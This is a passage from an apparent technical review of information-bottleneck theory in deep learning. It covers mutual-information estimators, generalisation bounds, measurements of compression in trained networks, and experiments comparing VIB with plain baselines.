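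These results also show that compressing the data first does not always work. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested LMI, which compresses X and Y before estimating their mutual information. When the true value was 4 bits, LMI returned 0.65 bits from 256 samples and 1.6 from 16,384. They had found in earlier work that compressing each variable by itself can miss what the two share. The protocol's critic also compresses, but it learns both encoders together from paired samples. On noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, however, using a network that other researchers had pretrained on the same kind of images let the protocol's estimate settle near 3 bits with far fewer samples than training from scratch needed.

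### Tighter bounds and better representations

Using a more accurate estimator as a training objective does not necessarily produce a better representation, because scrambling a code one-to-one leaves its mutual information unchanged but can make the code much harder to use.

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2020), Tschannen and colleagues cut MNIST digits into top and bottom halves and trained encoders, without labels, to maximise InfoNCE or NWJ estimates of the mutual information between the codes of the two halves. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from a code. In one experiment the encoder was invertible by design, so the true mutual information could not change during training, but the classifier's accuracy still improved. They also built invertible encoders that kept all the information but made linear classification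 worse.

Tschannen and colleagues also varied the critic. A flexible critic can get closer to the true mutual information, but it gave worse representations than simple critics that compare the codes through something like a dot product. A plausible reason is that a flexible critic can match codes even when they are poorly organized, so the encoder can score well without organizing them. A simple critic scores well only if the codes of matching halves point in similar directions, and such codes suit a linear classifier. They conclude that the success of these methods depends heavily on the choice of encoder and critic, and that mutual information alone cannot explain it.

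Their experiments maximise information between two views of an image, without the labels or compression of a bottleneck objective, but the same reasoning applies to the bottleneck's target term. VIB's lower bound on I(Z;Y) uses the classifier that will make the predictions. If the code contains the label in a form this classifier can't use, the bound is loose. This looseness is useful because training then pushes the encoder towards a code the classifier can use. A flexible critic would include the hidden information in its estimate, which would remove that pressure.

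### Which estimates to trust

When two variables have a few dimensions each and share a few nats of information, KSG takes little compute and is usually accurate, and the neural methods give similar estimates. With more dimensions, critic-based estimates are credible if the shared information is well below log K and the variables depend on each other through only a few hidden variables. A quick check for InfoNCE is to double the batch size. If the estimate rises by nearly log 2 (0.69 nats), it is still at its cap, and the true value is higher.

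Estimates far above log N depend on assumptions about the distribution, so they are only as reliable as those assumptions. The assumptions may hold, for example if the data are close to Gaussian or a language model fits the text well. Otherwise, two tests can expose a bad estimate. Shuffling the pairs should bring the estimate close to zero, and recoding the coordinates of X one-to-one should leave it unchanged. MINDE would have failed the second test on the 64-dimensional data above.

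For claims about compression, the direction of the bound matters most. A high value from a valid lower bound is good evidence that a code contains nuisance information, but a low value may only mean that the critic failed to detect it. Good evidence of compression comes from a low value of an upper bound, averaged over enough data, though a high value may only mean that the bound is loose. Someone who trains a noisy encoder with a known formula for p(z|x) can calculate both bounds. A deterministic encoder has no such formula, and for continuous inputs the mutual information may be infinite.

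## What theory proves about compression and generalisation

Compression is not strictly necessary for generalisation, although Tishby and Zaslavsky said it was. In the two-bit example, the classifier ignores the irrelevant bit. A more useful claim to test is that compression is sufficient, meaning that a small I(X;Z) guarantees a small generalisation gap. Proving this requires a measure of compression that behaves sensibly in real networks, and the proof must allow for an encoder that learns from the same examples as the classifier.

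### Infinite information and re-encoding

An ordinary network is deterministic, meaning it gives the same image the same code every time. I(X;Z) therefore equals the entropy of the code, which is infinite if the inputs are continuous and the network maps them one-to-one. In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) cite a proof by Goldfeld and colleagues that, for networks with strictly monotone activation functions, I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, the constant is 11 nats in every layer, both before and after training.

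ReLU units output zero for every negative input, so a ReLU network can give different inputs the same code. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that such a network can have finite I(X;Z|Y) for some continuous input distributions. But with finitely many inputs, I(X;Z) changes only when two of them start or stop sharing a code. A slight change to the weights usually does neither, so the gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Amjad and Geiger raised these objections in 2018 and, according to Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, credited the gains of methods like VIB to the variational substitutes and other techniques those methods use.

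Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, study a problem that arises even when the information is finite. If each input has exactly one label, the curve of best attainable pairs consists of two straight lines: information about the label rises one-for-one with information about the input until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. The corner, where Z is equivalent to the label, is the optimum already noted for every β strictly between 0 and 1, so varying β cannot trace the rest of the curve.

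The sloping part also contains codes of no practical interest. For example, let Z be the label with probability one half and a blank otherwise. With ten equally common classes, this code contains 1.66 bits about the input, all of it about the label, and no code with that much information about the input can contain more about the label. But the code is equivalent to finding the label and then discarding it half the time. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that a representation can be optimal under the bottleneck objective without being useful. They show that their results hold approximately when the labels are slightly noisy, and stress that the results do not depend on infinite information.

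Another defect arises because mutual information does not change under one-to-one re-encoding. For example, if a code takes the values 1 to 100 and values above 50 mean "cat", a single cut separates the classes. Renumbering the codes so that odd numbers mean "cat" leaves every information quantity the same, but a classifier then needs 99 cuts.

Mutual information also doesn't distinguish simple encoders from complicated ones. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2024) illustrates this with a threshold rule on the numbers between 0 and 1. If the inputs are uniform and the threshold is one half, the rule's output contains 1 bit of information about the input. So does the output of a rule that divides the interval into a million equal pieces and marks an arbitrary half of them. A few dozen examples are enough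 to locate the threshold roughly, but learning the arbitrary rule would take an example from nearly every piece.

### The exponential conjecture

Despite these defects, there is an appealing argument for compression. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

gap ≤ √( (2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n )

Intuitively, a code with I bits of information sorts inputs into about 2^I cells. With two classes, a classifier that sees only the cell can label k cells in 2^k ways. A standard result for finite sets of classifiers limits the squared gap between training and test error to roughly the logarithm of the number of classifiers, divided by the number of training examples n. Here that limit is k/n, or about 2^I/n. Each bit of compression would therefore halve the number of examples needed to guarantee the same gap.

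For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula limits the gap to 1 percentage point at 3.3 bits and 9 points at 10 bits. At 20 bits the limit is 296 points, which is vacuous because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 100 points.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two classes and a fixed set of features with entropy H. For a target gap ε, they split the feature values into frequent ones, with probability at least 2^(−H/ε), and rare ones. There can be at most 2^(H/ε) frequent values, and Markov's inequality limits the total probability of the rare ones to ε. Two classifiers that agree on the frequent values therefore have nearly the same error, which leaves a finite number of classifiers to consider. After allowing for sampling error, they find that the gap stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

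n ≥ (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The dependence on H is exponential, as conjectured, but ε also appears in the exponent. For a feature with ten equally likely values and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 2^206 examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues accept that the bound is trivial for many real problems and suggest using it to compare problems that differ only in entropy.

A better proof cannot remove ε from the exponent, because entropy is an average and a variable with H bits can have far more than 2^H values. Suppose a feature takes one common value 99% of the time, and more than 2^90 equally likely rare values share the remaining 1%. Its entropy can still be 1 bit. If the rare values can have any labels, a learner must see about half of them to guarantee an error below 0.5%. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that some features with 2 bits of entropy require as many as 2^100 examples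 to reach an error of 1%.

The same feature is a counterexample to the conjecture as written. Given a million examples, a learner that correctly labels every rare value it has seen and mislabels every other rare value has zero training error and 1% test error. With 1 bit of information, the conjectured limit at 95% confidence is 0.17%.

### An encoder that memorises

The argument about cells also assumes that the cells were fixed before training. In a bottleneck model, the encoder learns the cells from the training examples and their labels. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the encoder copies the training labels into a one-bit code. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the encoder assigns each training input its own label and every other input a 0. The classifier then outputs the code as its prediction.

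This model makes no training errors but gets half of all new inputs wrong. Its code carries at most 1 bit of information about the input, so under the conjecture, the gap for 60,000 examples should be at most 0.7 percentage points, but it is actually 50. The classifier could not overfit, since there are only four ways to label two codes. All the overfitting happened in the encoder, and I(X;Z) does not measure it.

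The information term alone cannot rule out the memorising encoder, because that encoder is about as compressed as an encoder can be. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that compressing the input cannot by itself explain generalisation when a network learns its features from the training data, and that the bottleneck needs an extra constraint.

### Two theorems that add what was missing

Kawaguchi and colleagues supply such a constraint. Their Theorem 1 first treats an encoder that does not depend on the training set, such as one pretrained on other data. With information in bits, it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

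gap ≤ G₃ √( (I(X;Z|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n ) + G₁/√n

The bound replaces I(X;Z) with the residual information I(X;Z|Y), so information that the code carries about the label does not increase the bound. The information term also now appears directly instead of as an exponent.

The proof divides the codes within each class into typical ones, whose probability is not much lower than average, and atypical ones. A new input gets an atypical code with a probability of order 1/√n, which contributes to the last term of the bound. There are at most about 2^(I(X;Z|Y) + C) typical codes, where C is a constant. A result on how far observed frequencies stray from true ones uses the logarithm of this number, which gives a term proportional to √((I(X;Z|Y) + C)/n).

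Theorem 2 covers an encoder φ that learns from the training set S. Apart from changes to the smaller terms, it replaces I(X;Z|Y) with the sum

I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)

The new quantity, I(φ;S), measures how much the encoder φ reveals about the training set S that produced it. To derive the bound, Kawaguchi and colleagues construct a list of encoders that almost certainly includes the learned one. The list contains about 2^I(φ;S) encoders, ignoring an additive term in the exponent. They then apply Theorem 1 to every encoder on the list and require all the bounds to hold at once. This requirement adds the logarithm of the list's length to the sum, which is where the I(φ;S) term comes from.

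The memorising encoder shows why the term is needed. Recording the labels of n examples from a large input space takes at least about n bits, so I(φ;S)/n is at least about 1 and the bound no longer guarantees a small generalisation gap.

The theorem holds for a cut at any layer, and the smallest bound applies. With the cut at the input, the encoder does nothing, so I(φ;S) is zero and the residual is all the input information that the label does not explain. Moving the cut deeper can only reduce the residual but can only increase I(φ;S), because more of the network counts as the encoder. At the output, the bound reduces to older results that use only the information between the whole trained model and its training set. Compression therefore helps if the encoder can compress without learning too much about individual training examples.

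Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control generalisation error, though "not the only or necessary way". They also call I(X;Z) alone an unreliable predictor of the generalisation gap. In their experiments, adding the encoder term improved the correlation with the gap.

### The size of the constants

Kawaguchi and colleagues show that the "constants" G₁, G₂ and G₃ in Theorem 1 grow at most logarithmically with the number of examples, but they can depend heavily on the code. G₃ is a sum over the typical codes of a class. Each code contributes its loss multiplied by the square root of its probability and by √(2C), where C is now the number of classes.

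Suppose there are ten classes, each with 2^r equally likely codes, and the classifier gets a tenth of the codes wrong. The residual is then r bits. The following values use 60,000 training examples and include only the residual's contribution to the bound.

| Residual, bits | Codes per class | G₃ | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 458 | 7.0 |

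Doubling the residual multiplies the contribution by 45. G₃ therefore still contains the exponential dependence that Theorem 1 seemed to remove. In the earlier example with rare feature values, G₃ exceeds 10^13, which is why the theorem does not contradict that example.

Sefidgaran and colleagues identified this problem in 2024. Kawaguchi and colleagues, however, prove that G₃ stays moderate if the codes' contributions, ranked from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially. This exponential decay is plausible for a code with a few common values, but it is an assumption about the trained model, and a small residual does not imply it.

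A second objection concerns noise. G₂ contains H(Z|X,Y), the randomness that the encoder adds to the code. Added to the residual, this gives

I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y)

so the bound depends on the total entropy of the code within each class. VIB compresses by adding noise, which lowers the first term and raises the second. Sefidgaran and colleagues point out that the same thing happens to the encoder term, where the constants add the randomness of the training algorithm and turn I(φ;S) into the full entropy H(φ). Kawaguchi and colleagues note that one can treat training with a fixed random seed as deterministic. The extra randomness then disappears, but I(φ;S) may rise to compensate.

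The 2024 critique also questions why I(φ;S) should stay bounded as the training set grows. This is a fair objection to reading Theorem 2 as a guarantee that the gap shrinks like 1/√n, but it does not show an error in the theorem, because the bound includes I(φ;S). If the encoder memorises proportionally more as the dataset grows, the bound does not improve.

### Counting descriptions instead

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, write that existing mutual-information bounds "become vacuous in most reasonable setups". They favour minimum description length, which measures how many bits or nats it takes to describe a set of codes with a scheme chosen under certain rules.

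Their approach, introduced in the 2024 paper, adds a hypothetical test set of n examples to the n training examples. The encoder produces codes for all 2n inputs, and a reference distribution Q, called a prior, assigns probabilities to the whole collection of codes. Q may depend on the inputs, the labels and the encoder. The only restriction is that swapping the codes of two examples with the same label must not change the probability. This symmetry prevents Q from using information about which examples were in the training set.

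The description length, MDL, is the average KL divergence from the encoder's distribution of codes to Q. The main theorem of the 2024 paper limits the average gap to

2 √( (2 MDL + C + 2) / n )

with C classes. The 2025 paper restates this result without the leading 2. The bound does not depend on the classifier at all, so it holds for any classifier that reads the codes.

The symmetry rule penalises the memorising encoder. Among inputs labelled 1, that encoder assigns code 1 to training examples and code 0 to test examples. Q must give equal probability to each of the roughly 2^n ways of distributing those codes. The table compares three deterministic encoders, using the best symmetric Q for each, with two equally common classes and n = 60,000.

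| Encoder | I(X;Z) | MDL/n, nats | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every input its true label | 1 bit | 0 | 0.016 |
| Copies training labels, gives other inputs 0 | Almost 0 | 0.69 | 2.4 (vacuous) |
| Gives every input its own code | All of H(X) | 20 | 12.6 (vacuous) |

The memorising encoder looks the most compressed of the three when compression is measured by mutual information. Description length ranks it correctly because it increases when an encoder treats training inputs differently from unseen ones. It also increases when an encoder keeps unnecessary detail about individual inputs, as the last row shows. Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound uses two separate terms to capture these effects.

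A related result in the 2024 paper bounds the average generalisation gap by √(2R/n), where R is the description length of the model's predicted labels. A threshold can divide 120,000 points on a line in only 120,001 ways, so R is at most 11.7 nats and the average gap is at most 2 percentage points. If the model can label the points arbitrarily, R can reach 83,000 nats and the bound is vacuous. The bound therefore distinguishes the threshold from the arbitrary rule, even though both outputs contain 1 bit of information about the input.

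The 2025 paper also tightens the limit on the average gap for models that fit their training data perfectly. The new limit is approximately MDL/n plus smaller terms, whereas the older one grows with the square root of MDL/n. When MDL is 1% of n, the limit falls from 28 percentage points to roughly 1.

### From the bound to a training penalty

The best Q in the table uses information that is unavailable during training, so a practical method needs a simpler Q. VIB's reference distribution and the per-class Gaussian mixtures that Sefidgaran and colleagues learn in the 2025 paper both treat each example separately, so MDL is the sum of the ordinary penalties over all 2n inputs. If the average penalty is p nats, MDL/n is 2p regardless of dataset size, and the 2024 bound is at least 4√p.

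With a penalty of 1 nat, that limit is 4. VIB's best results on MNIST came with penalties of 10 to 100 bits, which put the limit above 10. Even with the faster rate and no training errors, guaranteeing a gap below 10 points would take a penalty of about 0.05 nats per image. Description-length bounds can therefore be as vacuous as the ones they replace if the prior treats examples separately. In 2024, Sefidgaran and colleagues used almost the same calculation to argue against mutual information, showing that a prior of this kind leaves a term that more data does not remove.

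The training penalty in the 2025 paper also leaves out the imagined test set, because its examples are unavailable during training. This removes the part of MDL that made memorisation detectable. On the training examples alone, the memorising encoder's codes match their labels exactly, so a reference distribution for each class can fit them perfectly and the penalty falls to zero. The resulting penalty is close to CEB's, with a more flexible reference distribution. Training with it gave higher accuracy than VIB in the paper's own tests, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

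### Rounding and infinite information

Sefidgaran and colleagues also argue that mutual-information bounds fail for deterministic encoders, where the information may be infinite. Kawaguchi and colleagues had already addressed this case with binning. They round each code to the nearest of finitely many values, apply their theorem to the rounded model, and add 2C to the bound, where C now stands for the most that rounding can change the loss on any input. Coarser bins lower the information but raise C, so choosing convenient bins cannot by itself make the bound small. Kawaguchi and colleagues also give a version that adds Gaussian noise to the code and has a similar trade-off.

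The description-length bounds use nearly the same technique. They replace the encoder with a simplified one, measure that encoder's MDL, and add the resulting change in the average gap. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2024 paper that this technique would also work for the mutual-information bounds, so infinite information is not a decisive difference between the two approaches.

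In practice, the two results still differ in how they measure the damage from rounding. The binning result uses the worst change in loss on any input. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a single input that crosses the decision boundary makes C equal to 1 and the bound vacuous. The description-length version uses an average, so a few crossings have little effect. Binning therefore works better with a loss that changes smoothly with the code.

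Kawaguchi and colleagues call a bound nontrivial when it is finite, while their critics ask for one below the largest possible error. Rounding makes the bound finite but not necessarily that small, because a code with 100 coordinates and ten bins for each can still have an entropy of 332 bits.

Rounding also makes the measure sensitive to re-encoding, because the layout of the code matters at finite resolution. If we round the earlier code, with values 1 to 100, into blocks of ten, the blocks preserve the label perfectly when values above 50 mean "cat" but lose it when odd values mean "cat". Codes that form tight, well-separated clusters therefore have an advantage. Sefidgaran and colleagues connect this to geometric compression, the clustering of representations around a few centres, which they consider more relevant to generalisation than I(X;Z).

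### One distribution throughout

All these theorems compare performance on training examples with performance on new examples from the same distribution, and their proofs depend on the distribution being the same. Kawaguchi and colleagues rely on the frequencies of codes in the training set approaching their frequencies in new data. Sefidgaran and colleagues swap the codes of training and test examples, which is valid only if the two sets are statistically interchangeable.

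Neither argument applies under distribution shift. Suppose the background colour matches the label in every photograph from the original source, and a fixed encoder keeps only the colour. Its residual information and description length are both zero, and predictions from the colour are correct on every new photograph from that source. If the colours are reversed elsewhere, every prediction there is wrong. A tighter bound would not reveal the problem, because the generalisation gap on the original source is already zero.

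Adversarial attacks break the assumption in another way. An attacker's inputs may have almost no probability under the original distribution, so the model can fail on all of them without affecting the average loss that the theorems bound. The smoothness condition in the binning result does not help either, because it limits how fast the loss changes with the code but not how fast the code changes with the image.

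## Measurements of compression in trained networks

The idea that compression explains why ordinary networks generalise, even without a bottleneck penalty, draws heavily on one set of measurements by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017). In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, they trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer from 12 binary inputs. Only 4,096 input combinations are possible, so they could run all of them through a network at any point in training and calculate the information in each layer directly. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and all but the last used the tanh function, which limits a unit's output to between −1 and 1.

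Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) during training in every layer of 50 networks with different random initial weights. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next thousands of epochs, I(X;Z) fell, although the loss had no term for reducing it. They attributed the fall to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the training error is low, the gradient's variation between batches is larger than its average, so the weights drift almost at random. They argued that this drift favours compressed representations, and believed that the compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

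Their own results included an exception when they trained on only 5% of the inputs. The compression phase then also removed information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression.

### How binning and noise produce a finite number

A deterministic tanh network almost always gives different inputs different codes, so the true I(X;Z) for these 4,096 inputs stays at 12 bits throughout training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin, so they measured the entropy of the binned code, which rose and fell during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation with smaller bins, and the estimate approached a constant 12 bits.

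Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) use a single tanh unit in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* to show why binned information can rise and then fall. The unit has weight w and outputs tanh(wX), where X is a standard normal variable. With 30 bins, the binned information is as follows.

| Weight w | Binned information, bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

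With a small weight, the outputs fall into a few bins around zero. A moderate weight spreads them over the whole range. A large weight saturates the unit, pushing nearly all outputs to −1 or 1, so the bins show little more than the sign of X. The true information is infinite in every row because tanh is invertible. Weights usually grow during training, so this effect alone can make the estimated information rise and then fall.

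The alternative to binning is to measure information as if Gaussian noise had been added to the code. The result then depends on the code's scale. If a linear unit's output and the added noise both have variance 1, the noisy output contains half a bit about the input. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but raises the measured information to 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks with this property. They stress that a better estimator cannot solve the problem, since neither the bins nor the noise is part of the network.

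### Tanh, ReLU and random training

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases using the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit. Measured information in the ReLU layers rose throughout training. They found the same contrast with the KSG estimator and in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they added noise instead of binning. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, point out that a ReLU layer without a compression phase may still contain less measured information than the input. The ReLU result therefore counts against a late compression phase, but not against every kind of compression.

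Saxe and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that compression comes from random drift. They trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The gradients also went from mostly signal to mostly noise in networks that never compressed.

Total information about the input, I(X;Z), can also rise while information about nuisances, I(Z;N), falls. I(Z;N) is the quantity that matters for separating task from nuisance. In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, while total information kept increasing. The network discarded irrelevant information while it was fitting the task, rather than in a separate phase.

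### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information I(X;Z) finite by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, so the measurement describes the same network that makes the predictions. A little noise barely affected accuracy. On 10,000 MNIST images, the network made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

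Measuring the information took a lot of computation even for the 12-input network. The researchers' theory required 4 billion samples to guarantee a useful accuracy, but they used 4 million after checking that more did not change the estimates.

In the noisy tanh network, I(X;Z) rose and then fell, so compression can be real. It occurred because inputs from the same class clustered so closely that the noise blurred them together. If there are four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from the other, a layer that keeps all four distinguishable has 2 bits. This falls to 1.5 bits if two inputs from the same class merge, and to 0.81 bits if all three merge. Goldfeld and colleagues observed two such drops when they trained a single noisy unit on a problem of this form.

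The noise level determines whether clustering appears as compression. Doubling the noise in the 12-input network, from 0.005 to 0.01, left only mild compression, although the inputs still clustered. The larger noise already blurred inputs from the same class together before they clustered, so drawing them closer removed little information. Separating the two classes, meanwhile, added information.

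Binned entropy also tracks clustering, because clustered codes occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies of deterministic networks were measuring clustering. But binned entropy fails to track clustering in wide layers. In an MNIST network, even two bins per unit gave nearly all of 10,000 images a different code, so the entropy of whole layers barely changed. Individual units did compress, and in the last two layers distances within a class became smaller than distances between classes.

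### Compression without generalisation, and the reverse

Both groups found that compression and generalisation did not always occur together. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on 30% of the inputs, and the networks overfitted while compressing. Their linear networks never compressed, yet some generalised well and others badly, depending on the number of training examples relative to the size of the network.

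Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that keeps a layer's weight vectors close to perpendicular and of unit length, which stopped most units from saturating. Compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. Without the penalty, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing.

A single network that generalises without compressing is enough to show that generalisation does not require measured compression. The difference between 97% and 98% is much weaker evidence that preventing compression helps, because the penalty also changed the weights in other ways. Goldfeld and colleagues say only that compression and generalisation "may not be causally related".

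### Correlations in 216 small models

Counterexamples do not rule out a tendency across many networks. To look for such a tendency, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small models to sort points on a plane into five classes, with 50 points in each training set. The models had a noisy code, and training held one estimate of I(X;Z) at 1.5 nats, about half its unconstrained value. The researchers discarded 36 models with training accuracy below 85% and compared several measures with the generalisation gap in loss.

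I(X;Z) had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with the gap, so a linear fit accounts for 14% of the gap's variation (0.37 squared). The best measure, which added the information between the encoder and its training set to the residual information I(X;Z|Y), had a correlation of 0.41, which accounts for 17%.

I(X;Z) could still be predictive after training had fixed it because the constraint applied to one estimator on the training points, while the 0.37 correlation came from a looser upper bound on 500 fresh points. The estimator used in the constraint had a correlation of 0.29 on fresh points and −0.10 on the training points. Holding a quantity nearly constant also weakens its correlation with anything else, so the result is little evidence of what happens when I(X;Z) varies freely.

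The advantage of the combined measure is small. The 216 models include two sample sizes for measuring information, which Kawaguchi and colleagues analysed separately, so each correlation was probably calculated from about 90 models. If those were independent, the 95% interval around 0.37 would run from 0.18 to 0.54. The advantage also depended on rescaling the encoder term to have the same average as the residual information. Without this rescaling, which their theorem does not include, the sum had a correlation of only 0.02.

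### Correlations in 540 CIFAR-10 networks

In the larger study, Kawaguchi and colleagues used 540 deterministic networks without a bottleneck penalty. They varied the depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and choice of 15,000 training images, and added noise to the codes only for the analysis. They also reported Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. The table shows correlations with the gap in loss.

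| Measure | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;Z), lowest value in any layer | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Residual plus encoder information, lowest value in any layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Training loss | −0.81 | −0.84 |

The first row means that networks with more measured information usually had larger gaps, but not in proportion. Averaged I(X;Z) was therefore nearly as good as the combined measure for ranking networks, but much worse for predicting the size of the gap with a straight line. A few extreme values can cause this difference. Suppose 100 networks have gaps of 1 to 100, and a measure always rises with the gap but is enormous for the last network. The measure's Spearman correlation with the gap is 1, but its Pearson correlation is about 0.17.

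Part of the combined measure's advantage comes from how it summarises the layers. When both measures use the lowest layer value, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.72 for I(X;Z) to 0.85 for the combined measure, a much smaller improvement than over the 0.21 for averaged I(X;Z). The choice of noise also matters. When Kawaguchi and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer's largest activation, the Pearson correlation for averaged I(X;Z) rose from 0.21 to 0.71. The lowest layer value of I(X;Z) then reached 0.85, against 0.84 for the best combined measure, although the combined measure still ranked the networks slightly better.

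The estimates are also implausible as amounts of information. For one network, the estimate at the input was about 59,000 nats, but a CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed, so it cannot contain more than about 17,000 nats. The estimator is the loose CLUB bound. With equal Gaussian noise around every code, it reduces to half the average squared distance between codes, divided by the noise variance. The correlations are therefore better evidence about how widely codes spread than about I(X;Z), which fits the clustering account.

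Sefidgaran and colleagues (2025) write that experiments have shown "no consistent relation" between mutual information and generalisation error. It is fair to call the relation inconsistent. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Kawaguchi and colleagues' two estimators of I(X;Z) had Pearson correlations of 0.51 and −0.21 with the generalisation gap in the same networks. But a claim that no relation exists would conflict with the CIFAR-10 results, where most versions of the measure had a clear positive correlation with the gap.

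### From correlation to adding a bottleneck

A correlation across models can show that a measure is useful for prediction, and it can test whether a theory's terms move with the gap. Because the models differ in other ways, it cannot show what would happen to the same model if its representation were more compressed, which is what someone deciding whether to add a bottleneck wants to know. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 networks grouped mostly by batch size and weight decay. Either setting could change both the spread of the codes and the gap, even if the spread and the gap do not affect each other.

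A network with a small gap can also be inaccurate. Training accuracy in the 540 networks ranged from 54% to 100%. A network that scores 54% in training and 52% on new images has a gap of only two points, but it is worse than one that scores 100% and 87%. Networks with larger gaps in loss tended to have lower test error, with a Pearson correlation of −0.59. Training loss alone predicted the gap about as well as the best information measure did, so much of the measures' predictive power may have come from how thoroughly each network had fitted its training data.

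A correlation may also disappear when networks are trained to reduce the measure. In another set of small models, Kawaguchi and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.30 between binned I(X;Z) and the generalisation gap when they trained without a bottleneck penalty, and −0.04 when they trained with one. The penalty may have left too little variation in I(X;Z) to detect a correlation, or it may have reduced the measured information in ways that did not affect generalisation. For instance, when noise is added only in the analysis, a network can lower its measured information by shrinking its codes and enlarging the weights applied to them. In VIB, the noise is part of the model, so shrinking the codes does destroy information.

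Two studies from 2026 intervened on the network, and their results support different conclusions. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal generated by a three-dimensional system. The network also predicted rotated signals and systems it had not seen when it had a trained bottleneck layer, but failed on both without the layer, despite fitting the training data. However, the layer worked best when it was as wide as the input. The recurrent part of the network was also fixed, so removing the layer removed most of the network's ability to learn a representation. During training, an information-bottleneck loss first rose and then fell, while the prediction error fell steadily. The later fall in the loss could reflect more information about the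 target, less about the input, or both.

In *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, Tran (2026) directly controlled compression across 288 training runs, using a measure of how widely the codes spread relative to a fixed noise level. If Gaussian noise of that level is added to the codes, the measure times the number of code coordinates is an upper bound on the information the noisy codes carry about the input. Extra compression sometimes increased the loss on held-out data. Tran also notes that rescaling a network can greatly change such a measure without changing any prediction.

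## Controlled experiments on accuracy and corrupted inputs

Researchers can test directly whether a bottleneck helps by training the same architecture with and without one and comparing both on the same data. Both versions need equal tuning, and each needs several training runs because the error varies slightly with the random seed. Few published comparisons do all of this.

### The choice of baseline

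Alemi and colleagues compared a plain network with VIB on MNIST. The plain network misclassified 1.38% of the 10,000 test images, and VIB with β = 0.001 misclassified 1.13%, or 25 fewer images. If two equally good networks made independent errors at about these rates, the difference between their error counts would have a standard deviation of 16.

Tuning made nearly as much difference. Alemi and colleagues also tried a confidence penalty, which discourages overconfident predictions, and got an error of 1.36%. The researchers who proposed the penalty reported 1.17% for the same architecture, or 19 fewer errors. VIB made only four fewer errors than this better-tuned version. Alemi and colleagues attributed the gap between the two penalty results to slightly different settings. They called VIB a decent regulariser and said that showing it to be the best one would take much more experimentation.

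The experiments on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, used a published network with its weights frozen. Only a new, smaller network was trained, and its input was the 1,536 numbers that the frozen network computes just before its final layer.

| Classifier on the frozen features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The published network's own final layer | 80.4% |
| New layers, no bottleneck | 78.75% |
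| New layers, VIB with β = 0 | 78.87% |
| New layers, VIB with β = 0.01 | 80.12% |

VIB's accuracy was 1.37 points higher than the matched network's but 0.3 points lower than that of the original network, whose final layer is a linear classifier on the same features. The new layers had lowered accuracy, and the bottleneck recovered most of the loss. The matched network is the right baseline for measuring the bottleneck's effect on these layers, but the original is the right one for someone who only wants an accurate classifier. Alemi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to short training or poor settings. If so, the matched network probably suffered too, and better training might have narrowed VIB's lead over it.

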